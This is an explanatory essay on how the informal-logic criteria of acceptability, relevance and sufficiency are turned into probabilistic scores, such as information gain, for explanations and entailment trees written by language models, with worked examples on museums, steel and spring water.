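# Scoring Explanations for Acceptability, Relevance and Sufficiency: Informal-Logic Criteria as Automatic Metrics

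## Three criteria for a good argument, and why they are applied to explanations

Informal logic is the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in ordinary language and develops standards for telling good ones from bad. An argument consists of a claim, also called the conclusion, and one or more premises offered in support of it. The field's best-known standard is that the premises should be acceptable, relevant to the claim, and together sufficient for it. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, philosophers at the University of Windsor, published these three criteria in 1977 in *Logical Self-Defense*, an undergraduate textbook.

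Since 2024, computer scientists have turned the same criteria into scores for text written by language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce text. It can answer a question and, on request, add a few sentences on why the answer is right, which are called a natural-language explanation. These explanations tend to read smoothly whether or not their reasoning is sound, so a score that tracked the reasoning would be useful.

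### Why soundness was the wrong test

The traditional test of an argument is soundness. An argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its claim is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In the 1970s philosophy teachers tried this test on the arguments their students met outside the classroom and found that it worked badly. Govier, in *Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation*, recounts how students of Howard Kahane, who wrote an early textbook on fallacies, asked him how they could apply logic to the speeches of Spiro Agnew, the American vice president. Kahane concluded that formal logic was of very little use. He took his book's examples from American politics, and Johnson and Blair wrote theirs partly to supply Canadian ones.

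Validity caused the most trouble. Blair (2014), in *What Is Informal Logic?*, a keynote address on the field's beginnings, recalls that a teacher first had to translate a newspaper argument into logical notation, which usually simplified the sentences and so changed the argument. Many arguments that seemed perfectly good then came out invalid. The teacher could make them valid by assuming an unstated premise, but the premise needed was often plainly false.

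Govier gives the example of the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who argued that people should not learn to accept inflation as a fact of life because it leads to social inequities, makes contracts hard to arrange, and causes difficulties in international trade. These reasons give his claim some support, but he could still be wrong. To make the argument valid, one would have to add a premise such as "nobody should ever accept anything that has these three effects", which hardly anyone believes. Govier judges that the argument partly supports its claim, which a test with only two outcomes, valid and invalid, cannot show.

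Most everyday arguments are also defeasible, meaning that new information can remove the support the premises give a claim without showing any premise to be false. In Blair's example, Ellen's essay deserves a high grade because it is clear, thorough and well argued, and Jay's essay has the same qualities to the same degree, so it deserves a high grade too. The teacher then learns that Jay's essay was late and off the assigned topic. The premises are still true, but they no longer support the claim. Nobody could have listed every possible disqualifier beforehand, so adding premises would not have protected the argument from new information.

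The requirement that premises be true also has problems. Charles Hamblin, author of the influential *Fallacies* (1970), pointed out that a true premise doesn't help if nobody knows it is true, and that a reasonably probable premise is often good enough. An argument can also be sound but worthless. "Lima is the capital of Peru, therefore Lima is the capital of Peru" is valid and has a true premise, but it could not persuade anyone who doubted the conclusion.

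Informal logicians therefore replaced soundness with cogency. A cogent argument meets a standard of reasoning that suits the situation, which for Johnson and Blair means satisfying all three of their criteria. Validity became one of several ways for premises to be sufficient, suitable for a geometry proof but far too strict for an editorial. Informal logicians rejected deductivism, the view that an inference is either deductive or defective, and Johnson and Blair (2000), in *Informal Logic*, count the end of that view among the field's main lessons for philosophy.

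Blair also says there is no basis for attaching a numerical probability to the claim in the essay example. If he is right, this is a problem for most of the automatic metrics, which score arguments with probabilities. *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency* (Godden and Zenker, 2016) disagrees with him. It treats a probability as a measure of how firmly someone holds a claim, or how readily that person would retract it, and allows the number to be as rough as the occasion permits. On that reading, the teacher's confidence in Jay's grade was high and dropped when she saw the date on the essay. Johnson and Blair were less hostile to formal tools than the name "informal logic" suggests. Godden and Zenker quote them as saying in 1987 that informal logic "is not opposed to formal analysis". They objected to the idea that logical form settles whether an argument is good.

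### The criteria and their variants

In plain words, the three criteria ask the following.

- **Acceptability:** each premise deserves to be believed, given the evidence and the audience.
- **Relevance:** each premise makes some difference to how believable the claim is.
- **Sufficiency:** the premises together give enough support to justify accepting the claim.

Each has a matching fallacy. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists them as problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion.

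Johnson and Blair illustrated irrelevant reason with an exchange between two Canadian politicians. Grace MacInnis had charged the health department with promoting corn flakes, a food of little nutritional value. Marc Lalonde, the health minister, replied that the milk people have with their corn flakes has great nutritional value. Johnson and Blair called this irrelevant, since milk and corn flakes are different substances and the merits of one don't affect the merits of the other. *Logically Defending For Publication* (Konishi, 2010) reconstructs from the archives how both of the publisher's reviewers advised against the book in November 1975, and how one of them attacked this passage. The reviewer wrote that Lalonde might have been defending a different claim, that selling corn flakes is worthwhile because it gets people to drink milk. Johnson and Blair answered that this was exactly how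 Lalonde had changed the subject. I think most readers would side with them, but the reviewer's objection matters for scoring. A premise is relevant or irrelevant only to a particular claim, so anyone who rates relevance has to specify the claim first.

Some critics have called relevance superfluous, arguing that premises cannot be sufficient unless they are relevant. Blair grants this but keeps the criterion because people do put irrelevant premises into their arguments, and anyone evaluating an argument has to find those and set them aside before judging whether the rest are sufficient.

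Trudy Govier later kept the list's structure but renamed sufficiency "good grounds". Johnson added a fourth requirement in his book *Manifest Rationality* (2000): premises must be true as well as acceptable. McMaster University's *Ralph Johnson*, a set of seminar notes on that book, gives his reason, which is that it would not be rational to accept a claim on the basis of a false premise. As an example of a premise that is true but not acceptable, the notes describe a medieval writer arguing from the premise that the sun does not revolve around the earth, which his audience could not accept. In *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument* (1998), Johnson counts at least six objections to requiring true premises. The first is that it is hard to find out what is true, and harder in morals and politics than in science.

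Vorobej (2006) went further than Johnson by replacing acceptability with truth. He also added compactness, the absence of irrelevant premises. A scoring program needs the facts to rate truth, whereas rating acceptability requires some information about the readers and what they already have reason to believe. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair looked back after thirty years and concluded that all three original criteria still have a place, though in much-modified roles.

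### Why treat an explanation as an argument?

An argument gives reasons to believe a claim, while an explanation shows why something is so. English uses "because" for both. "The bridge must be shut, because no car has come over it since noon" is an argument, since the speaker doesn't know that the bridge is shut and infers it from the empty road. "The bridge is shut because the flood cracked a pier" is, in most conversations, an explanation, since everyone can see the barrier and the speaker is saying why it is there. A reason that works well in one can be useless in the other. The empty road is strong evidence that the bridge is shut, but it doesn't explain the closure, because the closure emptied the road. Govier devotes a chapter to the difference, and remarks in her second edition that later theorists paid it less attention than they paid to fallacies.

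The text a language model writes after its answer is called an explanation, but it serves as an argument for a reader who does not yet know whether to trust the answer. If she asks whether steel conducts electricity and the model answers yes, the sentences that follow are her grounds for believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes an argument as an attempt to resolve disagreement, or potential disagreement, by giving reasons, and a reader's doubt about a model's answer fits that description well enough.

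Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) adopt this view explicitly in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, where they judge an explanation by whether it is a good argument for believing the answer. They want systems that are "right for the right reasons", because a system can reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning, which cannot be detected by counting correct answers. The approach fits less well where the reader already knows the answer and only wants to understand it, because the premises then have no doubt to reduce.

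### Entailment trees

Weir and colleagues study explanations with a fixed structure, which makes them easier to judge than free prose. In strict logic, premises entail a claim if the claim cannot be false when the premises are true. Language researchers often use "entail" more loosely, to mean that a sensible reader who accepted the premises would then accept the claim. An entailment tree is an explanation in which each statement is meant to follow, in this looser sense, from the statements directly below it. Here is a small example.

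- Steel conducts electricity.
  - Steel is a metal.
  - Metals conduct electricity.
    - Metals contain electrons that can move freely.
    - A material whose electrons can move freely conducts electricity.

A decomposition is a single step of the tree, consisting of a claim and the two or three premises directly beneath it. This tree has two decompositions. The first supports the statement about steel, and the second supports the general statement about metals, which is a premise in the first.

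A program that builds such trees usually works from the top down. It turns a possible answer into a statement and prompts a language model for premises that would establish it. It discards premises that look illogical, then treats each remaining one as a new claim and repeats the process. A branch can stop when the program finds its last premise in a trusted source, such as a collection of science facts or Wikipedia. If the program accepts a bad decomposition near the top, the answer will lack support even if everything below that step is sound.

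The steel example can fail in three ways. Suppose the model writes, "Steel can be magnetized. Every material that can be magnetized conducts electricity." The claim would follow if both premises were true, but this explanation fails on acceptability because the second premise is false. Ferrite, the ceramic in many refrigerator magnets, can be magnetized but conducts electricity very poorly.

Now suppose it writes: "Steel is a metal. Metals conduct electricity. Steel mills employ thousands of people." All three premises are true and the first two are enough to support the claim, but the third fails on relevance because it has no bearing on the claim. A human reader would skip over it, but a tree-building program might spend part of its search trying to prove it. This is why Weir and colleagues care about irrelevant premises even in arguments that otherwise succeed. They also watch for redundant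 premises, which add nothing once the others are in place.

The premises "Steel is a metal" and "Some metals conduct electricity" are not sufficient to support the claim that steel conducts electricity. Both are true and relevant, but steel could still be one of the metals that do not conduct. Failures of this kind can be much harder to spot. One decomposition in Weir and colleagues' collection supports the statement that the film *Remedy* featured Frank Vincent, an actor from *The Sopranos* and from several mob movies by the director Ralph De Vito. Its premises are that Vincent appeared in *Remedy*, that he appeared in *The Sopranos* and several mob movies, and that De Vito directed several mob movies. These premises do not establish that the mob movies Vincent appeared in were the ones De Vito directed. The argument would read just as well if De Vito were replaced with Martin Scorsese,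 who was another of the possible answers.

Earlier projects had asked annotators a single question about each decomposition, roughly whether the reasoning goes wrong anywhere. Annotators applied different standards, some wanting something close to proof and others accepting common sense. Weir and colleagues replaced that question with separate ratings from 1 to 5 for each informal-logic criterion and for redundancy. Another 2024 paper, *TV-TREES* by Kate Sanders, Nathaniel Weir and Benjamin Van Durme, applied the criteria to entailment trees about television clips, where the evidence at the bottom of a tree can be a line of dialogue or a frame of video.

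## Information gain as a measure of support

Weir and colleagues' annotators rated premises from 1 to 5, but a program needs a quantity it can calculate. Several of the automatic scores are based on the idea that a premise supports a claim to the extent that learning the premise makes the claim less surprising. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, measures surprise in bits.

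### Surprisal and gain

P(C) is the probability of a claim C, a number from 0 to 1. The conditional probability P(C | R), read "the probability of C given R", is the probability of C for someone who takes the premise R as given. It equals P(C and R) divided by P(R). If it rains on 100 days of the year and the wind blows on 40 of those days, the probability of wind given rain is 0.4.

The surprisal of a claim is minus the logarithm of its probability:

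surprisal of C = −log₂ P(C)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A claim that is certain has a surprisal of 0, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A claim with probability 1/8 therefore has a surprisal of 3 bits, the same as three heads in a row from a fair coin. Replacing P(C) with P(C | R) gives the conditional surprisal, which is the surprise that remains once R is given.

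Information gain is the drop from one to the other:

gain from R = −log₂ P(C) − (−log₂ P(C | R)) = log₂ [P(C | R) / P(C)]

Conditional information gain is the further drop that a second premise brings when the first is already in place:

gain from R₂ given R₁ = log₂ [P(C | R₁ and R₂) / P(C | R₁)]

Both quantities are negative if the premise makes the claim less likely. The total gain cannot exceed the claim's initial surprisal, because no probability exceeds 1.

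*TV-TREES* (Sanders, Weir and Van Durme, 2024) defines I(x | y) as −log P(x | y) and calls it "information gain", but this quantity is the conditional surprisal. For a good explanation, the surprisal should be close to zero and the gain should be large. A reader who took the label literally would therefore conclude that the best premises contribute nothing. The paper's tests of relevance still work, because they compare the surprisal of a claim with and without a premise, and the difference is the gain.

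### A closed museum

A traveler has lost track of the days and does not know the opening hours of the city's museum. These are her probabilities for the claim "the museum is closed today".

| Premises given | Probability of the claim | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| "Today is Monday" | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| "The museum closes on Mondays" | 0.16 | 2.64 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.06 |

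Learning that it is Monday helps a lot, since many museums close on Mondays. Learning the museum's rule alone hardly helps, because as far as she knows, the chance that today is Monday is only one in seven. With both premises she is nearly certain, and the remaining 0.04 allows for exceptions such as a special holiday opening.

Together, the two premises provide 3.00 − 0.06 = 2.94 bits of information gain. If she learns the day first, the day provides 2.00 bits and the rule adds 0.94. If she learns the rule first, the rule provides 0.36 bits and the day adds 2.58. The total is the same in either order because the surprisal after the first premise is subtracted in one step and added back in the next.

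The shares differ because the premises work together, so each is worth 0.58 bits more when it comes second. Premises that overlap are worth less when they come second. Once the traveler knows that today is Monday, "yesterday was Sunday" adds no information. The gain from a premise therefore depends on the premises already given. A program that tested each premise alone would score the museum's rule at 0.36 bits and might discard it, although without the rule the traveler is left with even odds.

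### The impact factor

Godden and Zenker arrive at the same quantity through Bayes' theorem, which relates P(C | R) to P(R | C):

P(C | R) = P(C) × P(R | C) / P(R)

They call the fraction on the right the impact of the reason, written i. It compares how expected the premise is if the claim is true with how expected it is regardless. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of inductive support in the mid-twentieth century, called it the relevance quotient. Dividing both sides by P(C) gives i = P(C | R) / P(C), and taking logarithms gives

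log₂ i = log₂ P(C | R) − log₂ P(C) = gain from R

The information gain is the logarithm of the impact factor. A premise with an impact factor of 1 has zero information gain, and each doubling of the impact factor adds one bit.

For the traveler, "today is Monday" raises the probability of the claim from 1/8 to 1/2, an impact of 4 and a gain of 2 bits. The other form of the fraction gives the same impact, since finding the museum closed would raise the probability of Monday from 1/7 to 4/7, also by a factor of 4. As an example of no impact, Godden and Zenker take a coin's landing heads as a reason to believe that it landed at an even hundredth of a second. Heads is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so i is 1.

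All of this assumes that she fully accepts the premise. For a premise that someone accepts only in part, Godden and Zenker weight the impact of R and the impact of its denial by the probabilities she gives them after hearing the argument:

i = [P(R | C) / P(R)] × P_f(R) + [P(not R | C) / P(not R)] × P_f(not R)

P_f is her final probability. Suppose a passer-by tells the traveler that it is Monday and she ends up 90 percent sure. The impact of "Monday" is 4, and the impact of "not Monday" is 3/7 divided by 6/7, or 0.5. The weighted impact is 4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.65, so the gain falls from 2 bits to 1.87 and the probability that the museum is closed is 0.46.

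### Difference, gain and likelihood ratio

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over how to measure confirmation, the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. Information gain, which they call the log-ratio measure, is one candidate, and there are two main alternatives.

One measure of support is the difference P(C | R) − P(C), which Godden and Zenker use for the force of an argument. Another is the likelihood ratio, P(R | C) / P(R | not C), which compares how probable the premise R is if the claim C is true with how probable it is if C is false. Learning the premise multiplies the claim's odds (its probability divided by the probability of its denial) by this ratio. For the traveler, "today is Monday" raises the odds that the museum is closed from 1:7 to 1:1, so the ratio is 7.

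These measures can disagree about which premise did more.

| Rise in probability | Difference | Gain in bits | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 11 |

Each measure ranks a different row first. Information gain depends on how many times the probability doubles, so it can be largest for a claim that starts out improbable. The likelihood ratio is high when a premise removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt about a nearly certain claim, which multiplies the odds by about ten but adds only a few percentage points to the probability.

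Intuitions about particular cases don't consistently favor any of these measures. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 takes a person from no opinion to near conviction, while a claim at 0.02 is still almost certainly false, so it seems odd that the smaller rise has the larger gain. But suppose one piece of evidence raises an airliner's chance of crashing from one in a million to one in 100, and another raises a glider's chance from 26 to 27 percent. The differences are almost the same, yet the evidence about the airliner seems far stronger. The gain reflects this, at about 13 bits for the airliner and 0.05 for the glider. In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, Roche examines the philosopher Zalabardo's arguments that the ratio of the two probabilities, whose logarithm is the gain, is a better measure than their difference, and that the likelihood ratio is better than both.

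The measures also behave differently over a series of equally good reasons. Godden and Zenker describe someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.17 and then hears four independent reasons for it. Each reason has a probability of 0.25 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false. Her probability rises to about 0.25, then 0.36, then just under a half, and finally 0.61. The likelihood ratio is 5/3 for every reason, as it should be for equally good evidence. The information gain shrinks from 0.58 bits for the first reason to 0.33 for the last, because the claim has less surprisal left to lose. The difference between her new and old probabilities grows from 0.08 to 0.13. Scoring these reasons by information gain in the order they came would therefore give the last one a lower score only because of its position.

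Gain is not the only measure that adds up across premises. The entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the difference and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio do too. In the museum example, the traveler's total in plain differences is 0.835, which is 0.375 plus 0.46 if she learns the day first, or 0.035 plus 0.80 if she learns the rule first.

### The case against the log-ratio

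Milne, in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*, set out five conditions that any measure of support should meet and used them to argue for information gain, the log-ratio measure. Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, then showed that a slight variation of the argument leads to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio instead. According to the encyclopedia entry, there is now some consensus that the objections to the log-ratio are compelling.

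One objection to information gain is that it does not penalize padding a claim with irrelevant details. Take "the museum is closed today, and its founder was left-handed", where the founder's handedness has nothing to do with the day or the opening hours. "Today is Monday" multiplies the probability of this claim by 4, just as it does for the original, so the gain is 2 bits for both. Most people would say that the premise supports the padded claim less well, since it has no bearing on the second half. If one founder in ten is left-handed, the difference in probability falls from 0.375 to 0.0375 and the likelihood ratio from 7 to about 4.2. Brössel's *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* tests nine measures against the requirement that such padding lower support, and the log-ratio is one of only two that fail. A model could therefore pad its claims with details unrelated to its premises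 without lowering the gain, though the low final probability of the claim would reveal the padding.

Another objection to information gain is that it treats a claim and its denial unequally. John Maynard Keynes remarked in 1921 that an argument is as near to proving a proposition as it is to disproving its contradictory. This holds for the difference in probability and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, since on both measures a premise supports a claim exactly as much as it undermines the denial. But when a claim's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the claim gains 1 bit, while its denial falls from 0.99 to 0.98 and loses only 0.015 bits. A score based on information gain can therefore change with whether the claim is "the museum is closed" or "the museum is open".

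Information gain is also the same in both directions, unlike entailment, so it can give a proof and a weak hint the same score. Suppose that half the animals in a shelter are mammals and one in eight is a dog. "This animal is a dog" guarantees that it is a mammal, raising that probability from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1 bit. "This animal is a mammal" raises the probability that it is a dog from 1/8 to only 1/4, which is also a gain of 1 bit.

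In *State of the field* (2014), Crupi and Tentori argued that measures of information are a fruitful guide to measures of confirmation, since both the difference and the log-ratio can be built from them. Colin Howson replied in *Does information inform confirmation?* (2015) that the information measure behind the difference is defective. He argued that surprisal, which underlies the log-ratio, is a sound measure of information but yields a defective measure of confirmation.

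### Does the choice matter?

The choice of measure matters for many philosophical arguments. In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, Fitelson examined seven well-known arguments in confirmation theory and found that they are valid under some measures but not others. He preferred the difference measure to the log-ratio but found no compelling reason to prefer it to the likelihood ratio. Brössel identified four prominent arguments that no single measure makes valid together, so we can't identify the right measure by looking for one that validates all the good arguments.

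In *Confirmation*, Hájek and Joyce report that some philosophers look for the one correct measure of support, while others rely only on conclusions that hold under every reasonable measure. Joyce himself thinks the measures answer different questions. In their example, Ellen is a randomly chosen citizen of a town with 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists, and the claim is that she is not a Buddhist. Learning that she is a Baptist makes the claim certain, and so does learning that she is a Catholic, so both premises have the same small information gain of about 0.01 bits. But if she turned out not to be a Baptist, the probability of the claim would fall to 0.2, whereas if she turned out not to be a Catholic, it would barely change. The claim therefore depends far more on whether she is a Baptist than on whether she is a Catholic. Information gain doesn't capture this difference because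 it leaves out how probable the claim would be if the premise were false.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for scoring explanations. When the claim and its starting probability are fixed, the difference, the gain and the likelihood ratio all rise and fall with P(C | R), so they rank competing premises identically. A program choosing the best of five explanations for one answer would choose the same one with any of the three measures. The choice of measure matters when comparing explanations of different claims or averaging scores over a whole test set. An average of information gains, for example, gives the most weight to the claims that looked least likely at the start.

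All three also measure the change in a claim's believability rather than its final level. A positive test for a rare disease can multiply the probability of the disease many times and still leave it low. The sufficiency criterion concerns whether the final probability is high enough.

### Whose probabilities?

None of these formulas specifies where the probabilities come from. On the subjective view, they are a particular person's degrees of confidence, and the only firm requirement is that they obey the rules of probability, so the support a premise gives varies from person to person. Eva and Hartmann (2018) accept this in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, where they hold that "argumentation is learning" and that an argument's success depends partly on what the hearer believed beforehand. A resident who has known the museum's rule for years would get almost all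 of the 2.94 bits from hearing what day it is.

Carnap wanted probabilities that did not depend on anyone's opinions, so he listed every possible state of a small world and divided the probability among those states by a rule of symmetry. Hájek and Joyce work through a world with three objects, each of which may or may not have a property F. Under Carnap's preferred rule, the probability that the first object has F is 1/2, and it rises to 2/3 given that the second has it, a gain of 0.42 bits. But Carnap later found a whole range of rules that also allow learning from experience, and under these the gain from the same observation varies from almost nothing to almost a full bit. Logic does not determine which rule is right, and Hájek and Joyce conclude that Carnap ended up far from the unique measure he had hoped for.

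General premises also cause trouble, because many of them amount to "if" statements. Eva and Hartmann imagine gold buried in one of four regions, each equally likely. Someone says that if the gold is in the west, there is an even chance that it is in the southwest. The hearer already believed this, so nothing should change. But if she reads the "if" statement as logic textbooks do, as false only when the gold is in the west but not in the southwest, its initial probability is 3/4. Lowering that to 1/2 raises the probability of the northwest from 1/4 to 1/2, although she has learned nothing. Eva and Hartmann propose that she move instead to the nearest set of probabilities in which half the western probability lies in the southwest. Her old probabilities already meet that condition, so they don't change. The museum example avoids the problem by treating "the museum closes on Mondays" as an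 ordinary fact about its opening hours.

The main difficulty in scoring explanations by information gain is what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. A premise that someone already knows for certain cannot change her probabilities, so its gain is zero. Hájek and Joyce give the example of Einstein, who took the drift in Mercury's orbit as strong support for general relativity, although astronomers had long been sure of the drift. Explanations often have this problem because they tend to cite familiar facts. Gain is also limited when the claim being explained is familiar. If an electrician gives "steel conducts electricity" a probability of 0.99, the claim has only about 0.015 bits of surprisal left, and even a good explanation cannot gain more than that.

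The usual subjectivist remedy is to use the probabilities that the person would have had without knowing the evidence. For an explanation, that means imagining a reader who has not learned that steel is a metal or that metals conduct. Such a reader would also have to know much less about wires, tools and kitchen appliances, and the size of the gain depends on how much of that knowledge one removes. The same choice arises when a language model supplies the probabilities, since its training text will have included many statements about steel.

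## Acceptability: do the premises deserve belief?

The conditional probability P(C | R) takes the premise R as given, so a false premise, such as "every material that can be magnetized conducts electricity", can yield as much information gain as a true one. The acceptability criterion should catch such premises. Philosophers disagree about whether acceptability should require truth or something weaker.

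### Truth or reasonable belief?

The best case for requiring premises to be true comes from situations where everyone reasons well from false premises. Derek Allen (1997), in *Should We Assess the Basic Premises of an Argument for Truth or Acceptability?*, imagines a murder trial. The prosecution argues that White is the killer because his fingerprints were on the weapon, a hidden camera filmed him in the act, and he confessed voluntarily. The jury has strong reasons to believe all three statements, but all three are false. The jurors did nothing wrong, but Allen holds that false evidence gives no support to the claim that White did it. If premises only have to be reasonable to believe, their falsity does not count as a defect in the argument.

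Johnson adds, in *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument*, that theorists who drop truth as a criterion still use it. In their own textbook, he and Blair test relevance by supposing that the premise is true and considering what follows for the claim, and they define inconsistent premises as ones that cannot be true together. If the other criteria depend on truth, he argues, truth should be a criterion too.

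Govier makes the best case for acceptability, with an example from the history of science that Allen (2013) discusses in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*. Past scientists reasoned responsibly from many beliefs that we now think false, and Govier finds it unreasonable to say that none of their arguments was ever cogent. She also denies that truth is enough. The audience needs good reasons to believe a premise, and those reasons must not depend on its already accepting the claim. Hamblin objected that truth is a concept for onlookers with a God's-eye view. White's trial partly supports him, since nobody in the courtroom could have reached a different verdict by applying a truth test.

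The difficulty of establishing truth is a weaker objection to requiring true premises than it looks. Allen (1997) points out that knowledge also requires truth, and few philosophers would drop that requirement just because truth is often hard to determine. Acceptability can be hard to determine too, because it depends on a person's experiences and other beliefs, which an outsider may find harder to discover than whether the premise is true. But acceptability is sometimes clearly easier to determine. We can say that "there is intelligent life on other planets" is not an acceptable premise, although we don't know whether it is true.

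Allen proposes keeping both standards for different purposes. An argument is logically good only if its premises are true, and good relative to an audience only if that audience has good reason to accept them. The case against White was logically bad but good relative to the jury. This distinction suits machine-written explanations because a developer with access to the facts can check whether the premises are true, while a reader with only the explanation and her own knowledge can judge whether she has good reason to accept them.

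Neither standard requires the reader to be certain. In *The Place of Informal Logic in Philosophy* (2000), Freeman describes a jury that hears ten eyewitnesses say the accused parked a van outside a public building, and forensic evidence that the van carried the bomb. This evidence doesn't provide the strict certainty that some philosophers require for knowledge, but the jury is justified in convicting. Freeman suggests that a premise is acceptable when belief in it is justified in this everyday sense.

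Govier's textbook gives more specific conditions. A premise is acceptable if, for example, it is common knowledge, or if reliable testimony, a proper authority or another cogent argument supports it. In an entailment tree, the steps below a premise are its supporting argument, and the trusted source is the authority for the premises at the bottom.

### Two conditions on a tree

Sanders and colleagues turned acceptability into two conditions for their trees about television clips. In words, every statement in the tree should be complete, checkable and understandable to a person, and every lowest-level premise should be accurate given the clip and its transcript. In symbols, with I for surprisal and h for a statement, they wrote:

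I(h) ∈ [0, 1] for every h in the tree

I(h | clip and transcript) = 0 for every lowest-level h

The first formula does not match its description in the text. Surprisal starts at 0 and has no upper limit, so capping it at 1 excludes every statement below a certain probability. The paper does not specify the base of the logarithm, but this cutoff would be 0.5 in base 2 and about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

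Neither cutoff depends on whether a statement is complete or checkable. The traveler initially gives "The museum is closed today" a probability of 1/8, so it has a surprisal of 3 bits and fails. "The museum is open today" has a probability of 7/8 and passes, although anyone who can check one statement can check the other. The condition would also reject most of the trees it was written for. The television questions each have five possible answers. For someone who has not seen the clip and finds all five equally likely, each answer has a surprisal of 2.32 bits, so they all fail, including the correct one.

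Perhaps Sanders and colleagues meant that the *probability* of each statement should lie between 0 and 1, so that the statement can at least be true or false. That would be closer to their wording but still too weak. "Julius Caesar died with an even number of hairs on his head" would pass, with a probability of about one half, although nobody can check it.

In practice, people check this condition by reading the statements. Sanders and colleagues had annotators flag any statement that was malformed or impossible to interpret. Weir and colleagues gave the lowest score to any decomposition that contained a sentence fragment, or a premise whose "this" or "that" depended on another premise for its meaning. A tree-building program cannot look up "this makes it a good conductor" without knowing what "this" is.

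The second formula does match its description, but it sets a very high standard. Zero surprisal means a probability of exactly 1, which Godden and Zenker interpret as a commitment that a person would never retract. A viewer can seldom be that sure why a character laughed. Sanders and colleagues' annotators therefore rated each lowest-level premise on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the evidence contradicted it, 3 meant ambiguous, 4 meant likely, and 5 meant the evidence directly suggested or showed it.

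Relaxing the standard causes problems in larger trees, because small doubts accumulate. If a tree rests on eight independent premises, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all eight are true is only about 0.66. Averaging hides this, as when Sanders and colleagues score each tree by its mean acceptability. A tree with premises rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 then gets the same score as a tree with four premises rated 4, even though the evidence contradicts a premise in the first tree.

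### How doubt about a premise reaches the claim

A reader who only partly believes a premise should let it move her only part of the way. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the standard rule for this, now called Jeffrey conditionalisation:

new P(C) = P(C | R) × new P(R) + P(C | not R) × new P(not R)

The rule averages the claim's probability if the premise is true and its probability if the premise is false, weighted by how strongly the reader now believes that the premise is true or false. The weighted impact factor in the museum example is this average divided by the claim's starting probability.

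Suppose a hiker asks a chatbot whether the water from a mountain spring is safe to drink. It answers yes, because the park tested the spring last week and found no contamination. If that premise is true, she would put the probability that the water is safe at 0.98, and if it is false, at 0.40, since many springs are clean anyway. Before she read the answer, she gave the premise a probability of 0.2, which put the probability that the water is safe at about 0.52.

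The argument is strong if she accepts the premise. But the chatbot gives no source, and she knows that chatbots sometimes invent such details, so she is only 60 percent confident that the test took place and found nothing. The rule gives 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.4 ≈ 0.75.

| Confidence in the premise | Probability that the water is safe |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (before the explanation) | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 |
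| 0.8 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.98 |

A score that used only P(C | R) would report 0.98 in every row. Multiplying 0.98 by her confidence in the premise would instead give too low a value, 0.59 rather than 0.75, because it leaves out the chance that the water is safe even though the premise is false. Godden and Zenker similarly point out that even when a premise strictly entails a claim, the claim's probability need not equal the premise's, because the claim may be true for other reasons.

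Jeffrey's rule also assumes that whatever changed her mind about the premise affects the claim only through the premise. If a ranger tells her about the test while filling his own bottle at the spring, seeing him do so is further evidence that the water is safe, and she needs to count it separately.

With several doubtful premises, the same approach requires a probability for the claim under every combination of true and false premises. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) uses a related average to score the steps of a language model's reasoning. For k uncertain statements, it considers all 2ᵏ combinations of statements to include or leave out, and weights each by its probability. Ten statements make 1,024 combinations. Leaving a premise out is different from supposing it false. In the hiker's case, leaving it out returns the claim's probability to 0.52 rather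 than 0.40, so the average would be 0.79 instead of 0.75. This average is slightly too high when a premise's being false would make the claim less likely.

### Should a doubtful premise count at all?

Informal logicians usually treat acceptability as pass or fail. In Godden and Zenker's notation, a premise is acceptable if its final probability P_f(R) is at least some threshold tₐ. The threshold depends on the context and may differ, for example, between what someone sees for herself and what she remembers or hears from others. Johnson recommends applying this test first, so that unacceptable premises are removed before the rest are checked for sufficiency.

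Godden and Zenker think this can be a mistake because it discards information. Suppose the hiker sets a threshold of 0.85 for premises and claims alike, and a notice at the trailhead raises her confidence in the test to 0.8. The premise still fails, so under Johnson's procedure she ignores it and the claim stays at 0.52, whereas under Jeffrey's rule the claim rises to 0.86 and passes. Godden and Zenker's own numbers for this kind of case are inconsistent, since they make the premise and the claim together more probable (0.24) than the premise alone (0.2), but the hiker's numbers are consistent and lead to the same conclusion.

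A threshold is still useful for judging the explanation. The chatbot stated as fact something its reader had good reason to doubt, so the explanation should get a low acceptability score even if the claim holds up. But it is a mistake to ignore a premise that fails the threshold when estimating how probable the claim is.

### What happens when nobody checks

Weir and colleagues' collection shows what a score misses when it leaves out acceptability. It contains 267 decompositions for school science questions and 775 for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. Annotators rated how factual each premise was only in the science set. The Wikipedia questions depend on obscure details, such as an actor's year of birth, and Weir and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect an argument's audience to know them.

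Both sets included decompositions that argued for wrong answers. None of those in the science set received a passing sufficiency score (4 or 5 out of 5), but some in the Wikipedia set did.

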